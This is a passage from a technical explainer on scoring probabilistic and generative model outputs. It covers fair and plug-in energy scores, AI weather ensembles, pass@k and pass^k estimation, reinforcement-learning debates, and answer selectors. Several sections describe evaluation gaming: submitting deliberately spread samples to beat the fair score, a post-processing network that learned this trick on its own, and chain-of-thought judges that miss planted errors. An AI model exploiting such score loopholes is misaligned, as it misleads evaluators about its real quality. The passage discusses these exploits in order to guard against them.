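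Another proper method, which Allen and colleagues credit to Holzmann and Klar, scores only the flood days, after restricting each forecast to the part above the threshold. It tests how well the forecaster predicted the amount of rain, given that the rain was heavy. The accurate forecaster and the alarmist would tie because both expect 60 millimetres in a flood, so this method needs a separate check of how often each one predicts floods.

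Disasters can also result from several moderate events, such as three fairly wet days in a row. Allen and colleagues therefore extend the threshold method to vectors, with weighted versions of the energy score and the variogram score. For three-day rainfall, an evaluator could replace every sequence too dry to cause a flood with one fixed sequence, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then compute the usual energy score. The resulting score is still proper, and it ignores differences among harmless sequences.

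## Computing a proper score from a limited number of samples

The energy score is defined for a whole forecast distribution, but an evaluator usually has only K samples from it. The first term is easy to estimate as the average distance from the samples to the outcome. For the second, the evaluator adds up the distances between all ordered pairs of samples and then has to choose a divisor:

Plug-in: (1/K) Σi ‖xi − y‖ − (1/(2K²)) Σi Σj ‖xi − xj‖

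Fair: (1/K) Σi ‖xi − y‖ − (1/(2K(K − 1))) Σi Σj ‖xi − xj‖

The plug-in estimator treats the K samples as the entire forecast, each with probability 1/K. It averages the distance over all K² ordered pairs, including K pairs that compare a sample with itself and have distance zero. If the samples come from a continuous distribution, two independent draws would almost never coincide, so these zeros make the forecast look narrower than it is. The fair estimator leaves these K pairs out of the average.

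In the earlier pedestrian example, a forecast of (1.2, 0) and (0, 1.6) scored 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9 when those two points were the whole forecast. If they are two draws from a wider distribution, the fair estimate is 1.4 − 1 = 0.4. A single estimate is very noisy, but the average over many independent draws equals the exact score for any K of 2 or more. The correction is impossible with only one sample because there is no pair to compare.

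*On the effect of ensemble size* (Ferro, Richardson and Weigel, 2008) showed that the plug-in CRPS is too high by E|X − X′|/(2K) on average. The same formula holds for the energy score (scoringrules, *Ensemble forecasts*). For an accurate forecast, this excess is exactly 1/K of the score, or 17% with six samples and 5% with 20.

Plug-in scores therefore improve with more samples even if the model stays the same. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) reports benefits up to 256 samples, but warns that this bias complicates the comparison. The researchers used the plug-in energy score because they knew of no fair version for vectors. But a fair version exists, and *STIPP* (2026) uses it for weather forecasts over the French Alps.

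### Why the plug-in estimator favours narrow forecasts

The excess grows with the forecast's own spread, so a model can reduce it by narrowing its forecast. At the junction, where p is the true probability of a left turn and q the model's, the expected plug-in score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)/K

The expected score is lowest at q = (2Kp − 1)/(2K − 2), or at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. With p = 0.8 and five samples, the best q is 0.875. A model that uses this q has an expected score of 0.1875, compared with 0.192 for the accurate model. The fair estimator removes the last term, so its best q is 0.8 for any K.

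The table also shows the best spreads for a normally distributed outcome. They are the same in any number of dimensions if the outcome varies equally in every direction.

| Samples K | Best share of left turns (truth = 0.80) | Best spread for a normal distribution (truth = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.875 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

At the junction, this error is the opposite of the one the minimum-of-N score causes. With six samples, the minimum-of-N score favours sending 57% of cars left, while the plug-in score favours 86%.

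*Three recommendations for evaluating climate predictions* (Fricker, Ferro and Stephenson, 2013) gives the exact distortion for the CRPS. With K samples, the best-scoring forecast is the true distribution with a share 1/(2K) cut off at each end. With five samples, a model scores best if it never predicts the lowest or highest 10% of outcomes, which may be the ones that matter most.

The bias can also reverse a ranking. An accurate normal forecast has an exact expected CRPS of 0.56, and one with half the true spread has 0.61. With five samples each, their expected plug-in scores are 0.677 and 0.666, so the narrow forecast ranks better. This reversal occurs with six or fewer samples, and testing on more inputs would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

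With more samples, the correction often changes little. In *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, Ferro (2014) reports that the correction lowered the CRPS of two seasonal rainfall forecasts from 51 to 49 and from 42 to 39 millimetres per month. These changes were smaller than the standard errors and did not affect how the two forecasts ranked.

Other scores can have the opposite bias. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) found that the log score of a normal distribution fitted to a few samples favours forecasts that are too wide.

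### Two samples placed on purpose

Fricker and colleagues introduced the idea of a fair score, and Ferro gave it a general definition. Suppose a forecaster must submit K independent draws from some distribution F. A score is fair if its expected value, averaged over both the draws and the outcomes, is best when F is the true distribution. (The unbiased estimator of pass@k for programs also relies on independent draws.)

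The definition has to assume random drawing because no score can create an incentive for it. Given what a forecaster believes about the outcome, every set of K values has a definite expected score, and at least one set has the best expected score. A forecaster who is free to choose can submit that set, and so has no reason to draw at random.

Suppose a team submits two end points for every pedestrian, one 1 km to the east and one 1 km to the west. If the pedestrian ends up 5 metres to the north, each point is 1,000.0125 metres away. The points are 2,000 metres apart, so the fair estimator subtracts 1,000 metres and gives a score of 1.25 cm. If the pedestrian walks due east or west, the score is zero. Moving the points farther out brings the score closer to zero in every case, so this absurd forecast beats any honest one. The plug-in estimator subtracts only 500 metres, which leaves a score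 of about 500 metres.

Drawing the samples independently prevents this trick. If a model places each sample east or west at random, both land on the same side half the time and score about 1 km, so its average is about 500 metres under the fair estimator too.

At the junction, the equivalent trick is to submit one left turn and one right turn, which gets a perfect score of 0 whichever way the car goes. An accurate model that draws its samples independently averages 0.16. The advantage shrinks with more samples, but some remains. Submitting exactly four left turns and one right turn gives an expected score of 0.12, and submitting 16 left turns out of 20 gives 0.152. Samplers that space out their random numbers can gain a similar advantage even if nobody intends to cheat.

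When using the fair estimator, the evaluator therefore has to run the model separately for each sample, with fresh random numbers and no access to the other samples, and keep every result. If teams submit finished lists of paths, nobody can check how they chose them. The plug-in score is safer in that case because it treats the list itself as the forecast.

The plug-in version is also the right score for a planner that will receive exactly those paths and treat them as equally likely. The scoringrules package uses it by default because people usually have to make decisions from the samples they have, without access to the distribution behind them. The fair estimator instead measures how good the model's distribution is.

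### AI weather models

Weather centres produce many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions or with random changes to the model. They call the set an ensemble and each forecast a member. Some AI models now learn to produce ensembles by minimising a proper score, so the fair estimator's weaknesses have become a practical problem.

*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Training computes the score from only four members at a time in the lower-resolution version and two in the higher-resolution one. With so few members, the plug-in CRPS would train the model to be badly overconfident. The fair CRPS avoids this, and the two-sample trick doesn't work because each member receives independent random noise, so the model can't coordinate their forecasts.

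Another flaw of the fair CRPS is that if every member except one matches the outcome exactly, the remaining member can take any value without changing the score. Lang and colleagues were concerned that the low-precision arithmetic common in AI training would make such exact matches more likely, so they trained on an "almost fair" CRPS, a mixture of 95% fair and 5% plug-in. With four members, a remaining member that is 10 degrees off now adds about 0.03 degrees to the score. The mixture sacrifices little accuracy. With two members and a normally distributed outcome, the best spread is 0.95 times the true one, compared with 0.38 under the plug-in score.

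Lang and colleagues compared the AI model's 50-member forecasts with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble. The AI model improved scores, including the CRPS, by 5–20% for most measurements above the surface, but did worse high in the atmosphere. For forecasts up to 46 days ahead, they had only eight members per start date and used the fair CRPS.

In a later ECMWF study, a neural network learned a version of the two-sample trick on its own. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) examines methods that correct an ensemble after the weather model has produced it. Some of these methods adjust each member using information about the others, so the corrected members are no longer independent.

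Roberts first analysed a correction that rescales the ensemble mean and stretches the members away from it. The original forecasts were already reliable, with an ideal CRPS of 0.564. With three members, the correction that minimised the fair CRPS lowered it to 0.446, but made the spread 2.45 times as large as the typical error of the ensemble mean. With two members there is no best correction, because stretching them farther apart always lowers the fair CRPS.

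The same thing happened with real temperature forecasts. A network that shared information between members produced a spread about 20% too large when trained with nine members, and 2.8 times too large with three. In a nine-member test of forecasts two to six weeks ahead, this network appeared to improve predictions of departures from normal temperatures. With 100 members, its forecasts seemed worse than the uncorrected ones, although this test covered only 24 start dates. A network that corrected each member separately gave nearly the same results with nine and 100 members.

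*GenCast* (2023), which describes Google DeepMind's ensemble model, reports the plug-in CRPS instead of using the fair estimator. The paper explains that a large ensemble must reuse a limited set of starting conditions, so its members are not independent. The fair estimator would not account for this reuse.

*Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compares a 200-member ensemble with a 10-member one, and also rejects the fair CRPS. It reduces the larger ensemble to 10 evenly spaced quantiles, but this overcorrects for the difference in size. For a perfect normal forecast, the plug-in CRPS of 10 random draws is 10% too high on average, while that of 10 well-placed quantiles is about 1% too high. Picking 10 of the 200 members at random would have been fairer.

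When ensemble members are independent, the fair version of the score makes ensembles of different sizes comparable. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) and *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) both use it for this reason.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Both estimators need the distance between every pair of the K samples, so the computation grows as K². Fifty samples make 1,225 pairs, and 8,192 samples make 33.6 million. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2018) explains that, for forecasts of a single number, sorting the samples instead reduces the computation to order K log K. Sorting doesn't work for vectors because they have no natural order.

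A faster estimate of the spread term compares sample 1 with sample 2, sample 3 with sample 4, and so on. It needs only K/2 distances and is still unbiased if the samples are independent, but it is noisier. For a normally distributed forecast of a single number, its standard error is about 1.5 times as large as with all pairs. Comparing each sample with the next, and the last with the first, takes K distances and reduces the ratio to about 1.3.

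Producing a sample usually takes far more computation than measuring a distance, so these shortcuts are worthwhile mainly when there are thousands of samples or the outputs are very large, such as global weather maps.

### More inputs or more samples?

An evaluator limited to 2,000 samples from each model could draw two for each of 1,000 inputs or 100 for each of 20. The score on one input is noisy because the samples are random and because only one of the possible outcomes happened. Drawing more samples per input reduces only the noise from sampling, while averaging over more inputs reduces the noise from both sources.

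Testing both models on the same inputs and outcomes removes much of the noise, because a surprising outcome worsens both scores. The evaluator computes the difference dᵢ between the two scores on each input i, then averages them over the n inputs. The standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √n.

Pairing reduces the number of inputs needed to distinguish the accurate normal forecast from the one with half the true spread. If the evaluator could compute every score exactly, the expected gap would be twice its standard error with about 32 shared inputs. With separate inputs for each model, reaching that ratio would take about 830 inputs per model.

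With fair scores estimated from samples, the paired comparison needs more:

| Samples per input | Inputs needed | Total samples per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 820 | 1,640 |
| 5 | 275 | 1,375 |
| 20 | 88 | 1,760 |
| 100 | 43 | 4,300 |

Drawing five samples per input is most efficient here if extra inputs take no effort to obtain. But each input needs a recorded outcome, which may be hard to get. If adding an input takes as much effort as drawing 100 samples from each model, the best number rises to about 60. If only 50 recorded outcomes exist, the evaluator must draw many samples for each. These figures are for one easy comparison in one dimension, and detecting subtler errors takes more inputs and more samples. Marcotte and colleagues therefore treat the number of outcomes and the number of samples as separate limits on what a score can detect. A small pilot run can show which of the two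 adds more noise.

Gao and Sun (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison*, compare models whose densities are available by taking paired differences in log score. In one test, they compared versions of an image generator that remove noise in 50 and 100 steps, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero, favouring 100 steps. They point out that the difference between two models is much easier to estimate than either model's distance from the truth, because an unknown term that depends only on the true distribution cancels. The energy score has the same advantage, since the unavoidable uncertainty ½E‖Y − Y′‖ is the same for both models.

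The standard error formula assumes that inputs are independent. Extra samples for one input don't count as extra inputs, and neither do thousands of map points from one weather forecast or overlapping clips from one drive. Roberts treated the four start dates in each month as one block when estimating uncertainty, so 288 start dates gave 72 blocks. For driving data, an evaluator could average the differences within each recording and then compute the standard error across recordings.

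## Right-or-wrong outputs: pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

A program that fails its unit tests is simply wrong, so there is no distance from the truth to average. For outputs like this, a model's performance on a task comes down to one number, the probability p that a single output is correct. Three common measures each average a different function of p over the tasks in a benchmark:

pass@1 = average of p

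pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average of p^k

If the k outputs are independent draws, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. They all succeed with probability p^k, which is pass^k. With k = 1, both metrics equal pass@1.

pass@k is an oracle score, while pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", counts only unbroken success. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer-service agents, which get one attempt at each request and have to handle the same request properly every time.

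The three Codex problems described earlier give the following values:

| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 90% | 100% | 35% |
| p = 0.17 | 17% | 84% | 0% |
| p = 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Average | 36% | 63% | 12% |

A model can get a high pass@k by guessing. If it guesses uniformly among four options, it is right 25% of the time, and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. On multiple-choice questions, pass@k therefore means little without the guessing rate for comparison.

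### The average hides where the successes are

Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 30%. The first, an even model, solves each task with probability 0.3. The second, an all-or-nothing model, always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 30% | 97% | 2.7% |
| All-or-nothing | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Retrying helps the even model a lot if someone can recognise a correct output. It doesn't help the all-or-nothing model, but a user who learns which tasks that model can do doesn't need to check its outputs on those tasks.

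Neither pass@k nor pass^k can be computed from pass@1 alone, because both average a curved function of p and so depend on how p varies between tasks. If pass@1 is m, pass@k can be anything from m to 1 − (1 − m)^k, and pass^k anything from m^k to m. The two models above are at opposite ends of both ranges. Two runs per task are enough to start telling such models apart, since pass^2 minus the square of pass@1 is the variance of p across tasks.

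The τ-bench results show how much a real agent's success rate can vary between tasks. In each task, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed. The agent has to follow written rules and use the shop's database, and the grader compares the final database with the only outcome that the rules allow. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded about 61% of the time, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If p had been 61% for every task, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so the agent must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and done badly on others.

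pass^k measures the chance that the agent succeeds at the same task k times in a row, but a shop's next eight customers will usually bring different requests. If those requests are random picks from the benchmark, the chance that the agent handles all eight is pass@1 to the eighth power, or 2%. This number is the right one for a company that wants to know how often it will get through a series of different jobs without an error.

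The curves also show why the two measures can react differently to the same change. pass@k is most sensitive to tasks that a model almost never solves, and pass^k to tasks that it almost always solves. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models three times on each of its 300 tasks, although only nine of the models could take the tasks with images and video. When the evaluators made some of the agents' tools fail at random, pass@3 stayed roughly stable, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 percentage points. A modest loss of skill could cause this, since a fall in p from 95% to 85% on every task would lower pass^3 by 24 points and pass@3 by only 0.3.

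### Estimating the measures from n runs

Nobody knows p, so an evaluator runs each task n times and counts c successes. The standard estimates for one task, which the evaluator then averages over tasks, are:

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. Chen and colleagues gave the formula for pass@k, and Yao and colleagues added the one for pass^k.

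The formulas give the share of all possible groups of k runs among the n that contain at least one success (pass@k) or only successes (pass^k). For example, 10 runs with 3 successes form 252 groups of five, of which 21 contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 231/252, or 92%. Each group of k independent runs gives an unbiased estimate, so the average over all groups is also unbiased for any n of at least k. Chen and colleagues used 200 runs for values of k up to 100. C(200, 100) has 59 digits, so their code computes the ratio as a product of small factors.

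The plug-in estimate, which replaces p in the formulas with the observed success rate c/n, is on average too low for pass@k and too high for pass^k. If p is 80%, the true pass^8 is 16.8%, but the plug-in estimate from 10 runs averages 28.7%. Averaging over more tasks doesn't remove this bias, because it has the same direction on every task.

The unbiased formula has a different weakness: its estimates are noisy. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, the plug-in estimate of pass^8 is 0.8^8, or 17%, while the unbiased estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and interprets the 2.2% as the actual chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. That is a mistake, even if all eight users make the same request. With 10 runs and k = 8, the formula can only return 100%, 20%, 2.2% or 0%. The estimates average out to the right answer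 over many repetitions, but when p is 80%, the estimate for one task has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Eight successes in 10 runs are compatible with any p from about 49% to 94%, so pass^8 could be anywhere from 0.3% to 63%.

Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise. With 100 tasks like this one, the standard error would be 3 points. For a single task, n has to be much larger than k. Agarwal and colleagues ran a customer-support agent 16 times for each combination of task and simulated personality. On one task, pass^8 ranged from 0.23 to 0.50 between personalities, but the two scores differ by only one failure in 16 runs (two failures for 0.23, one for 0.50).

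The formulas also require n to be a number of independent runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake in which n is the number of unit tests for a single program and c is the number it passes. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a "pass@5" of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, although both programs are wrong. The paper presents this mistake as current practice, but its evidence is mostly synthetic. Its proposed remedy, reliability@k, is pass@k with the runs counted properly. The name is misleading because the measure still requires only one success in k runs.

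### A Bayesian alternative

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with an estimate of average success and an interval around it. In the simplest version, the evaluator first treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After c successes in n runs, the best estimate of p is (c + 1)/(n + 2), so 8 successes in 10 runs give 75%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The evaluator averages these estimates over the questions and combines their uncertainties. The method also allows grades other than right and wrong, such as partly correct or refused. Its leaderboard rule is to declare no winner if the intervals overlap.

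With the same number of runs per question, this estimate ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, because it is a fixed linear function of it. The method adds an interval that stays sensible even when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. The interval covers only the uncertainty from limited runs and treats the questions as fixed, so it can show that one model is better on these 30 contest problems, but not that it is better at contest problems in general.

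Hariri and colleagues also report that their method reaches a stable ranking in fewer runs than pass@k. They ran 11 models 80 times on each question from four mathematics contests. On BrUMO, one of the contests, the ranking matched the final one after about 27 runs on average with their method and about 49 with pass@k. This comparison is unfair to pass@k, because the "final" ranking is by average accuracy after 80 runs. pass@k measures something else and may rank the models differently however many runs there are, as in the example of the even and all-or-nothing models. The result is a good reason to use pass@1 rather than pass@k to rank models by average accuracy, and to avoid ranking by pass@k when runs are few.

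Assuming that all values of p are equally likely would also be risky for pass@k and pass^k. After 10 runs of the all-or-nothing model, the estimates would be 59% for pass@8 and 17% for pass^8, when both are exactly 30%. Under this assumption, p could still be somewhat above 0 after ten failures or somewhat below 1 after ten successes, and the eighth power magnifies these differences. An evaluator who wants Bayesian estimates of these measures should estimate the distribution of p from all the tasks together.

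### Running the same agent again

Most papers on AI agents report a single run of each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested how much the result depends on luck. The authors combined three open models, two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. In each task, an agent fixes a real software problem and unit tests check the fix.

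The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. For example, Qwen3-32B solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the tasks with one scaffold. Ordinary sampling variation can explain these differences. If the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of a single run's score is the square root of (pass@1 − pass^2)/N, where N is the number of tasks. With 500 tasks it can't exceed 2.2 points, and the observed standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8. On a 30-question mathematics contest, it could be as high as 9 points.

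The table compares two of the agents with what pass@1 would imply if every task had the same p.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@5 if p were equal | pass^5 | pass^5 if p were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 88% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99% | 49.1% | 10% |

Both agents lie well inside the two extremes. DeepSWE-preview solved about half of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only about one in six every time. (The paper's summary gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best and worst case. That figure is actually the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, and the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 for DeepSWE-preview alone is 37 points.)

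Setting the temperature to zero did not make the agents repeatable, because rounding and the way servers group requests still change the computation slightly. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens (pieces of text), then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and succeeded. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's pass@1 from 31.4% to 20.4% with one scaffold.

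Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true improvement of 2 points with 80% probability takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Many published improvements are of this size and rest on one run. The calculation covers only these 500 tasks.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models are more reliable. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each of the 165 research and office tasks in GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Their overall reliability score combines consistency between runs, robustness to rephrased instructions and failing tools, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Over the two years, this score improved moderately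 on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

One component, outcome consistency, is calculated for each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and an agent that improves from 10% to 50% on a task falls from 0.64 to 0. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure to be independent of ability, so it can stay flat while agents get better. They also found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Some of the smaller models' consistency may be reliable failure, which doesn't raise pass^k. The formula also overestimates consistency when there are only five runs, since an agent with a true success rate of exactly 50% scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

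Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, investigated why an agent that can do a task fails the next time. They used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer. An agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten, so the outcome varied on about 42% of the tasks. They then changed one thing at a time, with three runs per task. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass^3.

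| Model | Original | Clearer instructions | Cosmetic changes to the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% / 45.4% | 68.1% / 57.6% | 56.1% / 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% / 61.2% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 67.5% / 55.7% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% / 35.7% | 55.5% / 38.2% | 51.6% / 35.5% |

Clearer instructions helped all three models, mostly by making them more successful overall rather than more consistent. The gap between pass@1 and pass^3 narrowed by only 2 points for GPT-5 and widened for Kimi. The researchers consulted the grading scripts when writing the clearer instructions, so some of the original failures were reasonable readings of a vague request that didn't match what the scripts checked for. A real user could often supply the missing detail, but would first have to realise that it was missing.

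Removing the randomness from sampling raised pass^3 in two of three smaller models, from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%, but lowered it in the third, from 22.2% to 16.6%. All three still had a lower pass^3 than pass@1.

The study also compares conditions task by task. For each change, it counts the tasks that went from unreliable to solved in all three runs and subtracts those that went the other way. Clearer instructions gave GPT-5 a net gain of 48 reliable tasks. This paired count is more informative than two averages, which could stay the same even if many tasks became reliable or unreliable.

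Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, treat stability as one of four checks on a score that a benchmark has already recorded. The other three rerun the grader on the saved output, trace whether the agent computed its answer or made it up, and compare the agent's final claim of success with what happened. They applied the checks to five agents on 108 professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, with five runs per task. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of the tasks moved between bands (pass, partial or fail) across runs. Of 84 recorded passes, 19 (22.6%) survived all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 42.2% of 180 passes survived, and instability was the main reason for rejection.

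More than three quarters of the passes on the first benchmark failed the checks, but some of them may have been deserved, because a pass also fails if the grader can't run again offline. The stability check is also strict, and more runs would make it stricter. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five runs. Reporting an estimate of p for each task would avoid this problem, because the meaning of p doesn't depend on the number of runs.

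### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

pass@k is also the main evidence in a dispute about how language models learn to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, an automatic checker marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This raises pass@1 in mathematics and programming. The dispute is over whether the model learns to solve new problems or only becomes more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally.

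Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models, across several model families, training algorithms and types of problem. The trained models had higher pass@k at small k, but the base models overtook them at large k. The base models could also already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, could add new reasoning patterns.

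An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose each sample from a base model has a 40% chance of solving any problem in one half of a benchmark and a 2% chance in the other half. The model's pass@1 is 21%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the 40% to 90% but lowers the 2% to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, while pass@256 falls to 50%.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, offers an explanation of why training would erase the rare successes. Ideally, this training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a constant, which raises the chance of success on any problem the model sometimes solves. But real training uses only a small group of attempts at a time, and if p is 1%, a group of eight contains no success 92% of the time. The common method GRPO rewards each attempt relative to its group's average, so a group of eight failures gives the model almost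 nothing to learn from. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems make the model's outputs less varied overall, and the rare correct approach can disappear before training rewards it.

On this account, the losses should occur mainly on what Zhou calls boundary problems, where the base model's p is below 10% but high enough (above about 0.2%) to give it a fair chance of success in 256 attempts. Zhou tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics three times with different random seeds. Ordinary training did lose boundary problems. A modified version first draws eight attempts from the base model and, if none succeeds, keeps the trained model close to the base model on that problem. This improved both pass@1 and success at high k over ordinary training. The result supports the explanation, although it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model. The modified training preserves existing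 abilities but doesn't add new ones.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model's limit with a curriculum, a planned order of training problems. This is compatible with Zhou's mechanism, because a good curriculum could produce successes on problems that random attempts almost never solve.

Part of the disagreement is about words. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so with enough samples even a poor model would eventually write a correct proof. Whether a solution lies "within" the base model therefore depends on k, the number of samples the evaluator can draw, and a claim about a model's limits should state k. If training raises p from one in a million to one half, the user has in practice gained an ability. A drop in pass@256 matters to someone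 who can draw 256 answers and has a selector good enough to recognise a correct one.

### Excluding lucky guesses

The base models' advantage at large k might also come partly from luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, uniform guessing has a pass@256 of 23%. A model that narrows the answer down to 50 plausible values and guesses among them has a pass@256 of over 99%, even if it can't solve the problem.

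Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@k to exclude such guesses. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A second language model checks the reasoning in each solution with a correct answer, and the solution counts only if its reasoning passes. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that c is the number of solutions with a correct answer and reasoning that passed.

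The measure works only if the judge notices bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this with 720 correct solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. They made four damaged copies of each:

- one number in the middle of the reasoning is wrong, but the final answer is still right
- the last quarter of the reasoning is missing, but the final answer is still right
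- only the final answer is wrong
- the final answer is wrong, and so is every earlier mention of it, so that the reasoning appears to support it

Three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues used, assessed every copy three times, and each judge's majority verdict counted. They accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the undamaged solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of those with a wrong number in the middle. Cutting the last quarter of a solution also made little difference. For two of the judges, acceptance fell sharply only when the final answer was wrong, and it fell less if the reasoning agreed with the wrong answer. The judge Wen and colleagues used accepted most of the wrong answers too.

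The judges therefore mostly checked whether the answer looked right, which adds nothing when the measure already limits them to correct answers. However, the test used otherwise sound solutions with one local flaw, and a judge might treat a single wrong number as a slip. A lucky guess could have much worse reasoning, which might be easier to spot.

The gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k is also smaller for newer models. Using the same judge for all models, Taşaltı and colleagues measured an average gap of 19.7 points for the older Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points for newer ones. Newer models may guess less, or their bad reasoning may be more convincing. A judge that misses the planted errors can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

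Both measures also depend on settings that have little to do with reasoning. If a model reaches its length limit before it states an answer, the attempt counts as a failure. In one test, raising this limit changed pass@64 by more than 50 points, while the gap to CoT-Pass@64 stayed at zero. A judge can also reach its length limit, and a solution may then fail to get a majority even though no judge rejected it. A comparison of two models at large k should therefore give both the same length limit and report how many attempts reached it.

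## How much of the oracle's gain a real selector recovers

Because pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k outputs is right, no selector that picks from those outputs can do better. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the shortfall the generation-verification gap: pass@k minus the success rate when a real selector chooses among the same k outputs. (In some other papers, including *The Future of Facts* (2026), the term means the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them.)

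A gap of 20 points means little without knowing how much an oracle could have added. It helps to also calculate the share of the oracle's gain that the selector recovers:

(selector's success rate − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1)

This is 0 for a random pick, 1 for an oracle, and negative for a selector that does worse than a random pick. Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 responses per question from Llama 3.3 70B on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Their average results give these shares:

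| Selector | Success rate | Share of the oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (first response) | 68.4% | 0% |
| The model checks its own responses | 68.2% | −1% |
| Average of ten reward models | 69.1% | 3% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 16% |
| Best single reward model | 72.7% | 18% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 82% |
| Oracle | 91.9% | 100% |

(The paper prints 66.9% for self-checking, but its four results average 68.2%.)

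Weaver, the method developed by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, combines 33 reward models and language-model judges. It estimates each one's accuracy from how often they agree and from a few labelled questions, then gives the more accurate ones more weight. Weaver's results may not carry over to other data. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, picked answers by Weaver's score and got 86–93% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 but only about 43% on the science benchmark GPQA, where a single call to a judge did better (46–49%). Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, but they used a different version of Llama and a different set of GPQA questions from Iyengar.

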